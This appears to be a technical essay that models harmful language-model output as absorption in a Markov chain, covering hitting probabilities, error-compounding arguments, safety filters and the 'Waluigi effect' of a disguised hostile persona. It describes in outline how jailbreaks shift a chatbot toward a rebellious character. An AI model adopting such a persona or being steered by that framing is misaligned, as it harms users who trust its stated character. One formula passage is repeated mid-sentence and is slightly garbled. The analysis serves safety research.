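# Modelling harmful text generation as absorption in a Markov chain

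## Text generation as a Markov chain, and what absorption means in it

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the prefix. This repeats with the longer prefix until the procedure draws an end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit.

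Because each step involves a draw, one prompt can lead to many different outputs. Some may be harmful, such as working instructions for a weapon or a private person's home address. Developers usually test for this by sampling an answer and having a judge (a word list, a classifier, another model or a person) decide whether it is harmful. This tests only the sampled answer. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a model can refuse in that answer and still give considerable probability to harmful ones.

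Markov chain theory lets us reason about all the possible outputs together. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Some chains have absorbing states, which the process can enter but never leave. Standard formulas give the probability that such a chain ends up in a given absorbing state and the time it takes to get there. If each state is a piece of text, and harmful text is absorbing, these formulas give the probability that a long output ever turns harmful, and how soon. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what the states are and what "harmful" means, and different decisions lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

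### Prefixes, windows and labels

The most literal choice is to treat every prefix as a state. The chain can move from a prefix *s* only to *s* plus one more token, and it does so with the model's probability for that token. Kapoor and colleagues use this setup, in which the state after *i* generated tokens is the prompt plus those *i* tokens. The states form a prefix tree, with the prompt at the root and one branch for each possible next token. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along its path.

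This prefix chain involves no approximation. It has the Markov property because the state already contains the whole history, so there is no further past that could affect the next step. This holds for any sampling rule that depends only on the prefix. Temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the draw, changes the transition probabilities but leaves the chain exact (a later section covers its effects). Beam search is an exception because it keeps several partial outputs and compares them before choosing one.

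The prefix chain's size is a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, and the number of possible hundred-token outputs has 470 digits.

One way to get a finite chain is to use the fact that every model has a context window, a maximum number *K* of tokens that it can take as input. A longer text has to lose something, and the simplest procedure deletes the oldest token whenever it adds a new one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, took the text inside the window as the state. They proved that any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states. If the vocabulary has *T* tokens, there are *T* texts of length one, *T*² of length two and so on up to length *K*, which adds up to

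T(T^K − 1)/(T − 1)

states. Only *T* moves are possible from each of them, so nearly every entry in the table of transition probabilities is zero.

Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of 40 zeros and ones, in which each digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three digits was even or odd. Here *T* is 2 and *K* is 3, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They filled in the whole 14-by-14 table by prompting the model with every possible string. The table for a real model is too large to fill in this way. By their count, the table for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has about 10^9632 non-zero entries, compared with roughly 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

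In this window chain, texts shorter than *K* tokens are transient, meaning that the chain passes through them on the way to a full window and does not come back. Zekri and colleagues show that the full windows form a single recurrent class, so the chain always eventually returns to each of them and has no absorbing state. A harmful passage slides out of the window after *K* more tokens, and from then on it affects the chain only through what it led the model to write. The chain also never stops. A model of absorption therefore has to either add an end to the text or keep counting a text as harmful once any part of it has been.

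The window chain is also exact if the system drops the oldest token once the window is full. A system that stops at the limit or replaces old messages with a summary needs a different description.

Neither chain is small enough to write down, so people group prefixes to get numerical estimates. A judge gives each prefix one of a few labels, such as safe, risky or harmful, and each label becomes a coarse state. Counting how often one label follows another in a sample of outputs gives a small table of transitions.

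The sequence of labels is usually not a Markov chain. Each label is a function of the prefix, and a function of a Markov process need not be Markov, as *On the Rate of Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2013) notes. The grouping is exact only if it satisfies lumpability, a condition that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates the condition as requiring that, for any two groups A and B, every state in A have the same total probability of moving into B at the next step. These shared probabilities are the transition probabilities of the smaller chain.

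The paper's example is Kemeny and Snell's Land of Oz, where the weather is sun, rain or snow. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" because swapping the two leaves the transition table unchanged, so sun is equally likely after either. Merging sun with rain would fail because the chance of snow is one half after sun but only a quarter after rain, so knowing that yesterday was "sun or rain" isn't enough to work out the chance of snow today.

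Text fails the condition in this way. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no explicit violation yet, so a judge that looks for explicit violations may well label it safe. The same judge would also label an answer safe if it so far contained only the word "The". The two prefixes share a label but have very different chances of turning harmful in the next few sentences. Adding a "risky" label for the bomb fragment helps, but each label still covers texts that have little in common. A transition probability between labels is therefore an average over the sampled texts, and it may be quite wrong for a different mix of prompts.

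A prefix only grows, so the prefix chain visits each state at most once. If an answer begins with an insult and continues with an apology, the later prefix still contains the insult. The label can return to safe, though, because the judge may call the text harmful after the second sentence and safe after the fifth. Every claim that a model "recovers", or fails to, is therefore about labels and depends on the judge.

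### Harm that stays, and harm that a later sentence can undo

Suppose a text counts as harmful if it contains a particular private phone number. Every continuation of a text that contains the number also contains it, so the harmful set is closed under continuation, meaning that no branch of the prefix tree leads out of it. If we only need to know whether and when the number appears, we can merge the whole set into a single absorbing state without losing anything. Lumpability remains a problem only for groups of prefixes outside the set, because every prefix inside it stays there with probability 1.

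Some training data for safety filters treats harm as an absorbing state by construction. Qwen3Guard is a family of models that check the prompts and answers of other models, and one version labels each token of an answer as it arrives. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the training labels mark the first unsafe token and every token after it as unsafe. On new text, the trained classifier may still switch from unsafe back to safe.

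Other judges can change their verdict as the text continues. For example, a history lesson might open with a propaganda slogan and spend the next three paragraphs refuting it. The opening alone looks harmful, but a judge of the whole lesson would clear it. According to *FreoStream* (2026), filters that work on unfinished text often flag sensitive but benign content because they lack the later tokens. *PGuard* (2026), another filter of this type, compares a risk score for the text so far with a threshold at each position. This rule doesn't require a flag at one position to persist at the next.

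Even if a judge's verdict can change during generation, the harmful set is closed if it is defined as all prefixes by which the judge has triggered at least once, because later text cannot undo that. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses this criterion, counting an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time during generation. Kapoor and colleagues mainly apply their judge to continuations at the end of the branches, so a text that became harmful in the middle and then recovered can count as safe. With the same model and judge, the any-time harm rate can never be lower than the end-of-text rate, and it could be much higher if the judge's verdict changes often.

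A filter can also make a state absorbing when the model might otherwise have left it. In the standard arrangement that *FreoStream* describes, the system blocks generation as soon as the filter judges a token unsafe, which prevents any correction that might have followed.

Two smaller choices can also delay when harm registers, and under either one a brief lapse may not register at all. When testing answers, Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, a rule they took from the Qwen3Guard developers. A coarse chain for that rule has to track the previous prediction, so it needs a separate state for "flagged once". *PGuard* has an option to report a score only once every few tokens, on the grounds that risk tends to show in phrases and passages more than in single tokens.

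### Hitting probability, first-passage time and hazard

Let *H* be the harmful set. The hitting probability *h*(*s*) is the chance that the chain, starting from state *s*, ever enters *H*. When *H* is absorbing, this is also called the absorption probability. The first-passage time is the number of steps until the chain first enters *H*. The hazard is the chance that the chain enters *H* at the next step, given that it has not entered yet.

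If *s* is already harmful, *h*(*s*) is 1. For every other state that is not an end state,

h(s) = Σ P(s, s′) h(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. The reasoning takes one line: make one step, and from wherever the chain lands the problem starts afresh. For a prefix this means that the risk of an unfinished text is the average of the risks of its one-token extensions, weighted by how likely each token is.

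The equation alone does not determine *h*, because a function equal to 1 everywhere also satisfies it, and that would make every text certain to become harmful. The end-of-text token rules this solution out, because a text that ends without harm stays harmless, so *h* is 0 there. (In general, the hitting probability is the smallest non-negative solution.) End-of-text is therefore a second absorbing state, and many outputs are safe because they reach it before they reach harm.

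Often only a limited horizon matters, say the next 200 tokens. One can then start at the end of the tree, where each text either has or has not turned harmful, and apply the averaging rule backwards to the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues use this method, called backward induction, when the definition of harm concerns prefixes in the middle of a text. The full tree is far too large for this, and a later section describes how they cut it down.

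For a small chain there is a direct formula. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter of a free online textbook, derives it by sorting the states into transient and absorbing ones. Let *Q* be the table of probabilities for moves among transient states, and *R* the table for moves from transient to absorbing states. The matrix

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + …

Let *Q* hold the transition probabilities between transient states, and *R* those from transient to absorbing states. The matrix *N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, gives the expected number of visits to each transient state before absorption. Each row of *N* corresponds to a starting state, and its sum is the expected number of steps until absorption from that state. The product *NR* gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

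The textbook's example is a drunkard on a four-block stretch of street with home at one end and a bar at the other, who at each corner goes left or right with equal probability. From the corner nearest home, the walk lasts three moves on average and ends at home with probability 3/4 and at the bar with probability 1/4. The chapter proves that absorption is certain in any chain where every state has some path to an absorbing one. For a language model, the absorbing state reached can be the ordinary end of an answer, so the theorem doesn't imply that the model will eventually produce harmful text.

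Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, apply the same formula to the harmful states of a language model. They leave out states with no path to harm, which ensures that the inverse exists. They also assume that a refusal is absorbing, an assumption discussed in a later section. On the prefix tree, no prefix occurs twice, so the expected number of visits to a prefix, given by *N*, is the probability of ever writing it. The probability of harm is then the sum, over all harmless prefixes, of the chance of reaching the prefix times the chance that the next token makes it harmful.

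Filters have already been trained to predict a value very close to *h*(*s*). To build a filter that predicts harmful output before it appears, Kavumba and colleagues assigned each prefix the expected harmfulness of its likely continuations. With a yes-or-no judge and a closed harmful set, this value is the hitting probability over the length of the response. In the main set-up, they estimated it by sampling sixteen continuations per prefix, four from each of four open models, and scoring them with a separate safety model. On 813 unsafe responses, the largest filter trained this way flagged 92.6% in time, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen3Guard filter of similar size. The value therefore seems learnable from a prefix, although these results are based on continuations from only four models, and the model being monitored might continue the same prefix differently.

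### An example with three labels

Take one step per sentence, and suppose the labels follow each other with these probabilities. The numbers are invented.

| Present sentence | Next: safe | Next: risky | Next: harmful | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Risky | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The harmful and end-of-text states are both absorbing. The hitting probability h(x) is the chance of reaching the harmful state from state x. For the safe state, h(safe) = 0.90 h(safe) + 0.02 h(risky), which simplifies to h(safe) = 0.2 h(risky). For the risky state, h(risky) = 0.30 h(safe) + 0.50 h(risky) + 0.10. Solving these equations gives a hitting probability of 4.5% from safe and 22.7% from risky.

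The matrix formula gives the same answer and also shows how long the chain spends in each state. Starting from safe, it spends on average 11.4 steps in the safe state and 0.45 in the risky one before it either turns harmful or ends. About half of the risk falls within the first ten sentences, where the chance of harm is 2.3%. The hazard, which is the chance that an output still in progress turns harmful at the next sentence, is zero for the first sentence after the start because a safe sentence never leads straight to a harmful one. It is about 0.2% for the second sentence, then climbs towards 0.46% and levels off. Outputs that turn harmful take 13.6 sentences on average to do so.

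If we remove the ending and add its probability to that of staying in the same state, a safe sentence leads to another safe one with probability 0.98 and a risky sentence to another risky one with probability 0.60. The chance of harm then rises from 4.5% to 100%, and reaching harm from a safe sentence takes 210 sentences on average. A safe stretch lasts 50 sentences on average and a risky one 2.5. Each risky stretch ends in harm one time in four, so the chain needs an average of four rounds of 52.5 sentences. The chance of harm rises because the text can no longer stop, not because the model behaves worse within a text. The next section gives a general argument from hazards to bounds of this kind.

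So far harm has been permanent. Suppose instead that the judge's verdict can change, and that a harmful sentence is followed by a risky one with probability 0.2 and by another harmful one otherwise. If the text still has no ending, the chain is certain to visit the harmful state repeatedly. The first visit still takes 210 sentences on average, because hitting probabilities and first-passage times depend only on what happens before the first entry. But a harmful spell now lasts five sentences on average, and the chain then takes an average of 160 sentences to get from risky back to harmful. In the long run, about 3% of sentences (5 in every 165) are harmful, even though the chain is certain to reach the harmful state.

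If the probability of return drops from 0.2 to 0.001, harmful spells last 1,000 sentences on average and make up 86% of a long run. The harmful state is then nearly absorbing, because the chain can leave it but usually stays for a long time. In an output of ordinary length, this would be hard to distinguish from true absorption.

These figures assume that the three labels form a Markov chain. Suppose instead that the 2% chance of going from safe to risky is an average over two equally common kinds of prompt, with a 4% chance on one kind and zero on the other. With the original endings restored and harm permanent again, this makes little difference. The hitting probability from safe is 8.3% on the first kind of prompt and zero on the second, so 4.2% overall, close to the 4.5% from the pooled chain. Without endings, harm is still certain in the pooled chain, but half of the outputs never actually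 turn harmful, however long they run.

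## The argument that every long output eventually goes wrong

Since 2023 Yann LeCun, a deep-learning researcher at New York University and formerly at Meta, has argued that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on a single slide. Inside the tree of all possible token sequences lies a smaller tree of correct answers. Each new token has some probability *e* of stepping outside the smaller tree, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

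P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With *e* at 1%, this gives a probability of 37% for a 100-token answer and 0.004% for a 1,000-token answer. LeCun concludes that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." without a major redesign. By including "non-toxic", he extends the argument to harm. In the Markov chain, *e* is then the hazard, and everything outside the smaller tree is an absorbing state.

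Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun acknowledges that independence is "a very strong assumption", then describes the drift away from reasonable answers as exponential.

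### Survival as a product

The general theory of first-passage times needs only the last assumption, that failure is permanent. Write λ_t for the hazard at token *t*. To survive *n* tokens, a text must survive each one in turn, so

S(n) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_n).

This holds even if errors depend on each other, because each λ_t is conditional on the text having survived so far. LeCun's formula is the special case where every hazard equals *e*.

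If the hazard never drops below some floor ε > 0, then S(n) is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero, so failure is certain in an endless text. Failure is also certain under the weaker condition that the hazards add up to infinity, because 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) and so S(n) is at most exp(−(λ₁ + … + λ_n)). If the hazards have a finite sum and each is below one, there is a positive chance of never failing. Beyond some point in the text, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, so a text that reaches that point without failing has more than a one-half chance of never failing afterwards. The chance of reaching that point without failing is also positive, because it is a product of finitely many positive factors.

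Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved this result with the end-of-text token in place of failure. In one of their examples, the chance of stopping at step *t* is 1/(e^t + 1). This chance is always positive but falls so fast that the text ends with a probability of only about 0.70. In another, the chance is 1/(t + 1), which also tends to zero, but slowly enough that the text is certain to end.

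The product formula gives these chances of failure for three invented hazards:

| Hazard at token *t* | Within 100 tokens | Within 10,000 | Within 1,000,000 | In an endless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | 100% |
| 0.01/t | 5.1% | 9.3% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 0.01/t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The first two rows have almost the same chance of failure at 10,000 tokens, and in both, failure is certain in the limit. But with a hazard of 0.01/t, the chance of failure reaches one half only after more than 10^29 tokens. We can therefore conclude very little from certainty in the limit about any text that a model will actually write.

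Real outputs also stop. Du and colleagues proved that models built on the Transformer, the standard architecture, always terminate if they sample from their full distribution. They showed that the probability of the end-of-text token never falls below a positive minimum. The same reasoning gives every other token a positive minimum probability, though an astronomically small one, so a model that could never stop would eventually write any given harmful string. In practice, the risk depends on whether the text turns harmful before it ends. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning the text harmful and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending it, harm comes first about 1% of the time.

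### A bound that needs no list of hazards

The hazards in the product are averages over all texts still running, and they change with the mix of prompts. A different method bounds the risk from one particular starting prefix. Suppose we can find a function *V* that assigns a number to every prefix and meets three conditions:

1. *V* is never negative.
2. *V* is at least 1 on the harmful set.
3. From any prefix outside the harmful set, the next token raises *V* by at most *c* on average.

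Then the chance of harm within *n* tokens is at most V(start) + cn.

The proof tracks *V* until the text turns harmful or reaches *n* tokens, whichever comes first. If the text ends earlier, *V* keeps its last value. The third condition implies that the expected final value of *V* is at most V(start) + cn. The first two imply that this expected value is at least the probability of harm, because *V* is at least 1 if the text turns harmful and never negative otherwise. If *c* is zero, *V* is a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average, and the bound holds for outputs of any length.

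For a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000, we can set *V* to 0 on harmless prefixes and 1 on harmful ones. The bound over 10,000 tokens is then 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. In the three-label example of the previous section, we can use the hitting probabilities as *V*, which are 0.045 on safe, 0.227 on risky and 1 on harmful. Their expected change at each step is zero, so the bound from safe is 4.5% at any horizon, which is also the exact chance of ever reaching harm. The hitting probability is always the best possible *V* with *c* = 0. Finding it means solving the original problem, but any overestimate that meets the conditions still gives a valid bound.

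Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate and use it to verify control systems and randomised programs. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake on verifying noisy systems over a finite period.

Nobody can yet verify a useful *V* for a real language model, because the third condition has to hold at every harmless prefix. We can check one prefix by running the model once and averaging *V* over the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens. But there are far too many prefixes to check one by one, and neural networks have no simple structure that would let one algebraic argument cover them all. Checking a random sample could miss the rare prefixes where *V* jumps, which are the ones an attacker would look for. If an average over typical texts is enough, we can count the harmful outputs directly, without *V*. The filter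 of Kavumba and colleagues, which predicts how harmful a prefix's continuations will be, is a natural candidate for *V*, but its training doesn't guarantee any of the three conditions.

Two recent attempts apply barriers to a model's internal activations instead of its text. *BarrierSteer* (2026) learns a safe region from labelled examples and steers the activations towards it. The paper states that this gives no worst-case guarantee. The safety data are finite while the space of possible generations is enormous, and an activation that looks safe can still lead to unsafe text after the later layers and sampling.

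In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for an idealised model. They treat the network's depth as continuous time and adjust the first token's representation so that a smooth toxicity score of the last token stays at least a fixed distance below a threshold. Their barrier function grows without limit as the score approaches that distance. They leave out sampling, so their result doesn't bound the chance that a sequence of random draws turns harmful.

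### Errors that a model can correct

Most replies to LeCun dispute the assumption that errors are permanent. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error rises and then falls within one output. Miranda proposes to test a two-state chain in which the model can return to the right track, but has not yet reported results. If the model goes off track with probability *e* per step and returns with probability *r*, the long-run chance of being on track is r/(r + e) instead of zero. For *e* = 1% and *r* = 10%, that is about 91%.

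Whether this reply works depends on what counts as leaving the tree. If the tree contains every prefix that can still lead to an acceptable answer, then leaving it is permanent by definition, but a mistake that the model could still correct hasn't left it. Self-correction then makes *e* smaller and leaves the formula intact. For harm that no later text can undo, such as a leaked phone number, self-correction is no answer to LeCun, and only the size and shape of the hazard matter. (A later section covers recovery from other kinds of harm.)

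LeCun's defenders in the same discussion also argue that one error makes later errors more likely. A model trained to imitate human text has seen few examples of recovering from its own mistakes. If it wrongly writes in a chess analysis that the queen has been captured, it continues as if that were true.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a very simple task. Models were given a list of five-letter words with integer values and asked to keep a running sum as new words came in. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. When the researchers inserted errors into the chat history, models did worse at turn 100 the more errors there were, and this was true of larger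 models too. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, so length alone also had an effect.

For these models the hazard rises, which is worse than LeCun assumed. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops faster than independent errors would predict, typically after 10 to 300 items. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that this happens because small errors in the attention computation add up until they cross a threshold. But Sinha and colleagues found that past mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. One of these, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So writing one token at a time does not by itself make the hazard rise. All three papers also measure wrong answers on mechanical tasks, and a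 model that makes more mistakes on such tasks need not become more likely to write something harmful.

### Errors that fall on a few tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant hazard instead. They argue that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry much risk, while the rest follow almost automatically from the context. With *k* key tokens among *n*,

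P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. Suppose e_key is 1% and e_non is zero. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, the answer is correct with probability 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token carried the 1% risk.

The chance of success falls with length at a rate that depends on how *k* grows. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, the chance falls as a power of *n*, much as with the hazard 0.01/t above. If *k* grows like the square root of *n*, it falls faster, but still more slowly than an exponential. In both cases, failure is eventually certain. There is a chance of never failing only if *k* stops growing and the errors on other tokens also have a finite sum.

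Arbuzov and colleagues cite studies in which key tokens make up roughly 5% to 10% of a text. This is weak support for slow growth in *k*, because if the share is fixed, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They present slow growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark. For harm, it is plausible that a few tokens are decisive, since whether an answer starts with a refusal or with compliance may settle most of what follows, but a very long output could contain many such decisions.

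### Ord's half-life, and how to tell whether a hazard falls

The best-known data on failure over long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took human experts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a human. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, so if it succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord explains this by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task.

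If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, METR measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% lengths are four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, while a constant hazard predicts about three times.

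In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where *s* sets the time scale and *k* the shape. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is smaller. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which would mean that agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early part of a task.

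*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such curves cannot support this conclusion. If tasks differ in difficulty, the hard ones fail early and the easy ones remain, so the average hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard μ. Two independent runs of length *t* both succeed with probability e^(−2μt), which is also the chance that one run would survive a task twice as long with the same hazard. Averaged over tasks, the rate of double success at one hour should equal the rate of single success at two hours, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If the average hazard falls over the course of a task, the single-success rate will match the one-hour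 double-success rate at a length of more than two hours, and if it rises, at a length of less than two hours.

Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the earlier release, the runs suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the later release, they suggested one for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way, and this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. Even a clear rise could have another cause, since a task's difficulty for an AI agent may grow faster than the time a human needs for it. Researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle this.

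This is easier for harmful text, because a judge can check every prefix of an output and record when it first turns harmful. Differences between prompts would still make the average hazard fall, so the test would need many outputs from each prompt. A later section reports hazards that researchers have measured over the turns of a conversation.

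## The Waluigi effect: can a harmful character become permanent?

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on LessWrong in March 2023, offers a reason why a well-behaved model should have the hazard assumed in the previous section, and why a lapse should be permanent. Its terms come from Nintendo's video games, in which Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of the hero Luigi. A "luigi" is the helpful character that a developer wants a chatbot to play. A "waluigi" has the opposite traits but can pass for a luigi.

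Nardo defines the Waluigi effect as the tendency for a model trained to have some property to become easier to push into the opposite. The post gives several reasons. Rules mostly turn up in texts where someone breaks them. Once a character's traits have been specified, which takes a lot of information, reversing them takes very little more. Stories with a hero also tend to have a matching villain. If this is right, asking for a helpful assistant also makes a disguised opposite more likely, but that opposite need not take over. Nardo separately conjectures that these opposites, or waluigis, are "attractor states" of the model, which in Markov chain terms would form an absorbing or nearly absorbing region.

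### A mixture of characters

A model trained on internet text has learned to continue the writing of many different kinds of people. Nardo therefore treats its prediction as a weighted average over possible characters:

P(next token | text) = Σ wᵢ(text) Pᵢ(next token | text),

where Pᵢ is the prediction for character *i* and wᵢ(text) is that character's current weight. The weights follow Bayes' rule, at least roughly. Each character's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability that this character would have produced the text so far.

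Nardo's example is a chatbot whose prompt makes it declare that it hates croissants. The declaration fits both a character who really hates them and one who loves them but is lying to the authorities of a "breakfast tyranny". If the chatbot ever says it loves croissants, the sincere character's weight drops to zero. No anti-croissant remark can reduce the liar's weight to zero, because the liar makes such remarks too. Nardo concludes from this asymmetry that a long enough conversation will always end with the waluigi, and that a single line of dialogue can cause the switch.

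As an invented example, suppose the bad character starts with a 1% weight and has a 5% chance of performing a revealing act at each step. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the good character, which never performs such an act. Each harmless step multiplies the odds of the bad character by 0.95, while one revealing act makes them infinite. Nardo connects this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a step gives on average for the true character over a rival. The divergence is about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) per step if the good character is the true one, and infinite if the bad one is.

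### Why an ideal predictor rarely switches

Commenters under the post accepted the asymmetry but rejected the conclusion. A harmless step is weak evidence for the good character, but the evidence accumulates. After *n* harmless steps, the weight of the bad character is

0.01 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.01 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.99),

and the hazard is 5% of that. It starts at 0.0005, falls to about 0.00004 after 50 steps and to 0.000003 after 100. These hazards have a finite sum, so by the argument in the previous section there is a positive chance of never switching.

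The total chance follows from multiplying the predictions together. At each step, the ideal predictor's probability for the next token is the mixture's probability for the longer text divided by its probability for the shorter one. When we multiply these ratios along a text, everything cancels except the mixture's probability for the whole text, Σ wᵢPᵢ(text). The predictor therefore produces each text exactly as often as if it had drawn one character at the start and kept it throughout. With probability 99% that character is the good one, which never reveals anything. The chance of a revealing act within *n* steps is

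0.01 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ),

which never exceeds 1%. A constant hazard of 0.0005 would instead give 99% after 10,000 steps. Nardo's argument goes wrong by treating the hazard of the first step as if it applied to every later step.

The same reasoning works for any number of bad characters, whatever the rates at which they reveal themselves, and the limit is then their combined starting weight. In one commenter's example, the good character always writes "A", the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and each has a starting weight of 50%. The chance of seeing a "B" never exceeds 50%, however long the text.

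This limit is only useful if the mixture gives significant weight to characters who stay good forever. If every character eventually turns bad, the limit is 100%. One commenter asked why a model's predictions should come from a mixture that includes "behave like luigi (forever)". Nobody can measure how much weight a real model gives such characters, so the objection based on this limit refutes the claim that a switch must happen but doesn't show that a switch is unlikely.

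The calculation also assumes that the model writes all of the text. In a conversation, the user writes part of it and can shift the weights by any amount, so a starting weight of 1% gives no protection against a user who chooses words to raise it. According to Nardo, jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) work this way. The user writes what a rebellious character typically hears in fiction, for example that the rebellion has come to set it free.

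### A predictor that forgets

Other commenters defended Nardo by pointing to the context window. A model that can use only the most recent text loses older evidence, so the weight it gives the bad character cannot keep falling.

Suppose the predictor uses only the last 100 steps and recalculates from the starting weights each time. Once those 100 steps are all harmless, another harmless step changes nothing, because it replaces an older harmless one. The weight stays at about 0.006% and the hazard at about 3 in a million. A switch is therefore certain eventually, but it takes about 330,000 steps on average.

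| Predictor | Revealing act within 100 steps | Within 10,000 | Within 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard of 0.0005 | 4.9% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| Ideal, unlimited memory | 0.99% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Memory of 100 steps | 0.99% | 3.9% | 95% |

The same forgetting lets the predictor switch back. After a revealing act, the good character has zero weight for as long as the act stays in memory. The predictor then continues as the bad character, which still behaves harmlessly in 95% of steps. If it produces 100 harmless steps in a row, the last revealing act drops out of memory and the good character regains its weight. The average wait for such a run is

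(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) / (0.05 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) ≈ 3,400 steps.

The predictor thus alternates between about 330,000 steps without a revealing act in memory and about 3,400 steps with one. In the long run, the bad character accounts for about 1% of the text, which is almost exactly its starting weight. Revealing acts occur on average once every 2,000 steps, the same rate as at the first step, but they come in clusters. Memory loss makes the switch certain but doesn't increase the bad character's share of the text.

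These figures come from a toy model, and the result depends on how the bad character behaves after it reveals itself. In one commenter's version, it then stops pretending and misbehaves at every step. Its memory always contains a revealing act, so it never returns to good behaviour. Nardo used the same assumption in a follow-up post later that month, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (2023). That model has a friendly and an unfriendly token, and in the long run its context window contains only unfriendly ones. Whether real text resembles this version is an empirical question, and it depends on how often villains in the training data behave well for long enough that their earlier misbehaviour drops out of memory.

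The wait for a switch also depends on the length of the memory. With a memory of 1,000 steps and the other numbers unchanged, the average wait is more than 10²⁵ steps. Nardo suggested in the comments that training would already have removed characters who reveal themselves often, leaving ones that each wait for a particular phrase. When a character reveals itself less often, the predictor has less evidence to lose, so a switch can come sooner. But even at the revealing rate that makes the wait shortest, the average wait for a character with a starting weight of 1% is about 270 full windows. The smallest window among the models tested in *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) is 131,000 tokens, which would make the wait about 35 million tokens, so forgetting can hardly explain a chatbot that turns hostile within an afternoon.

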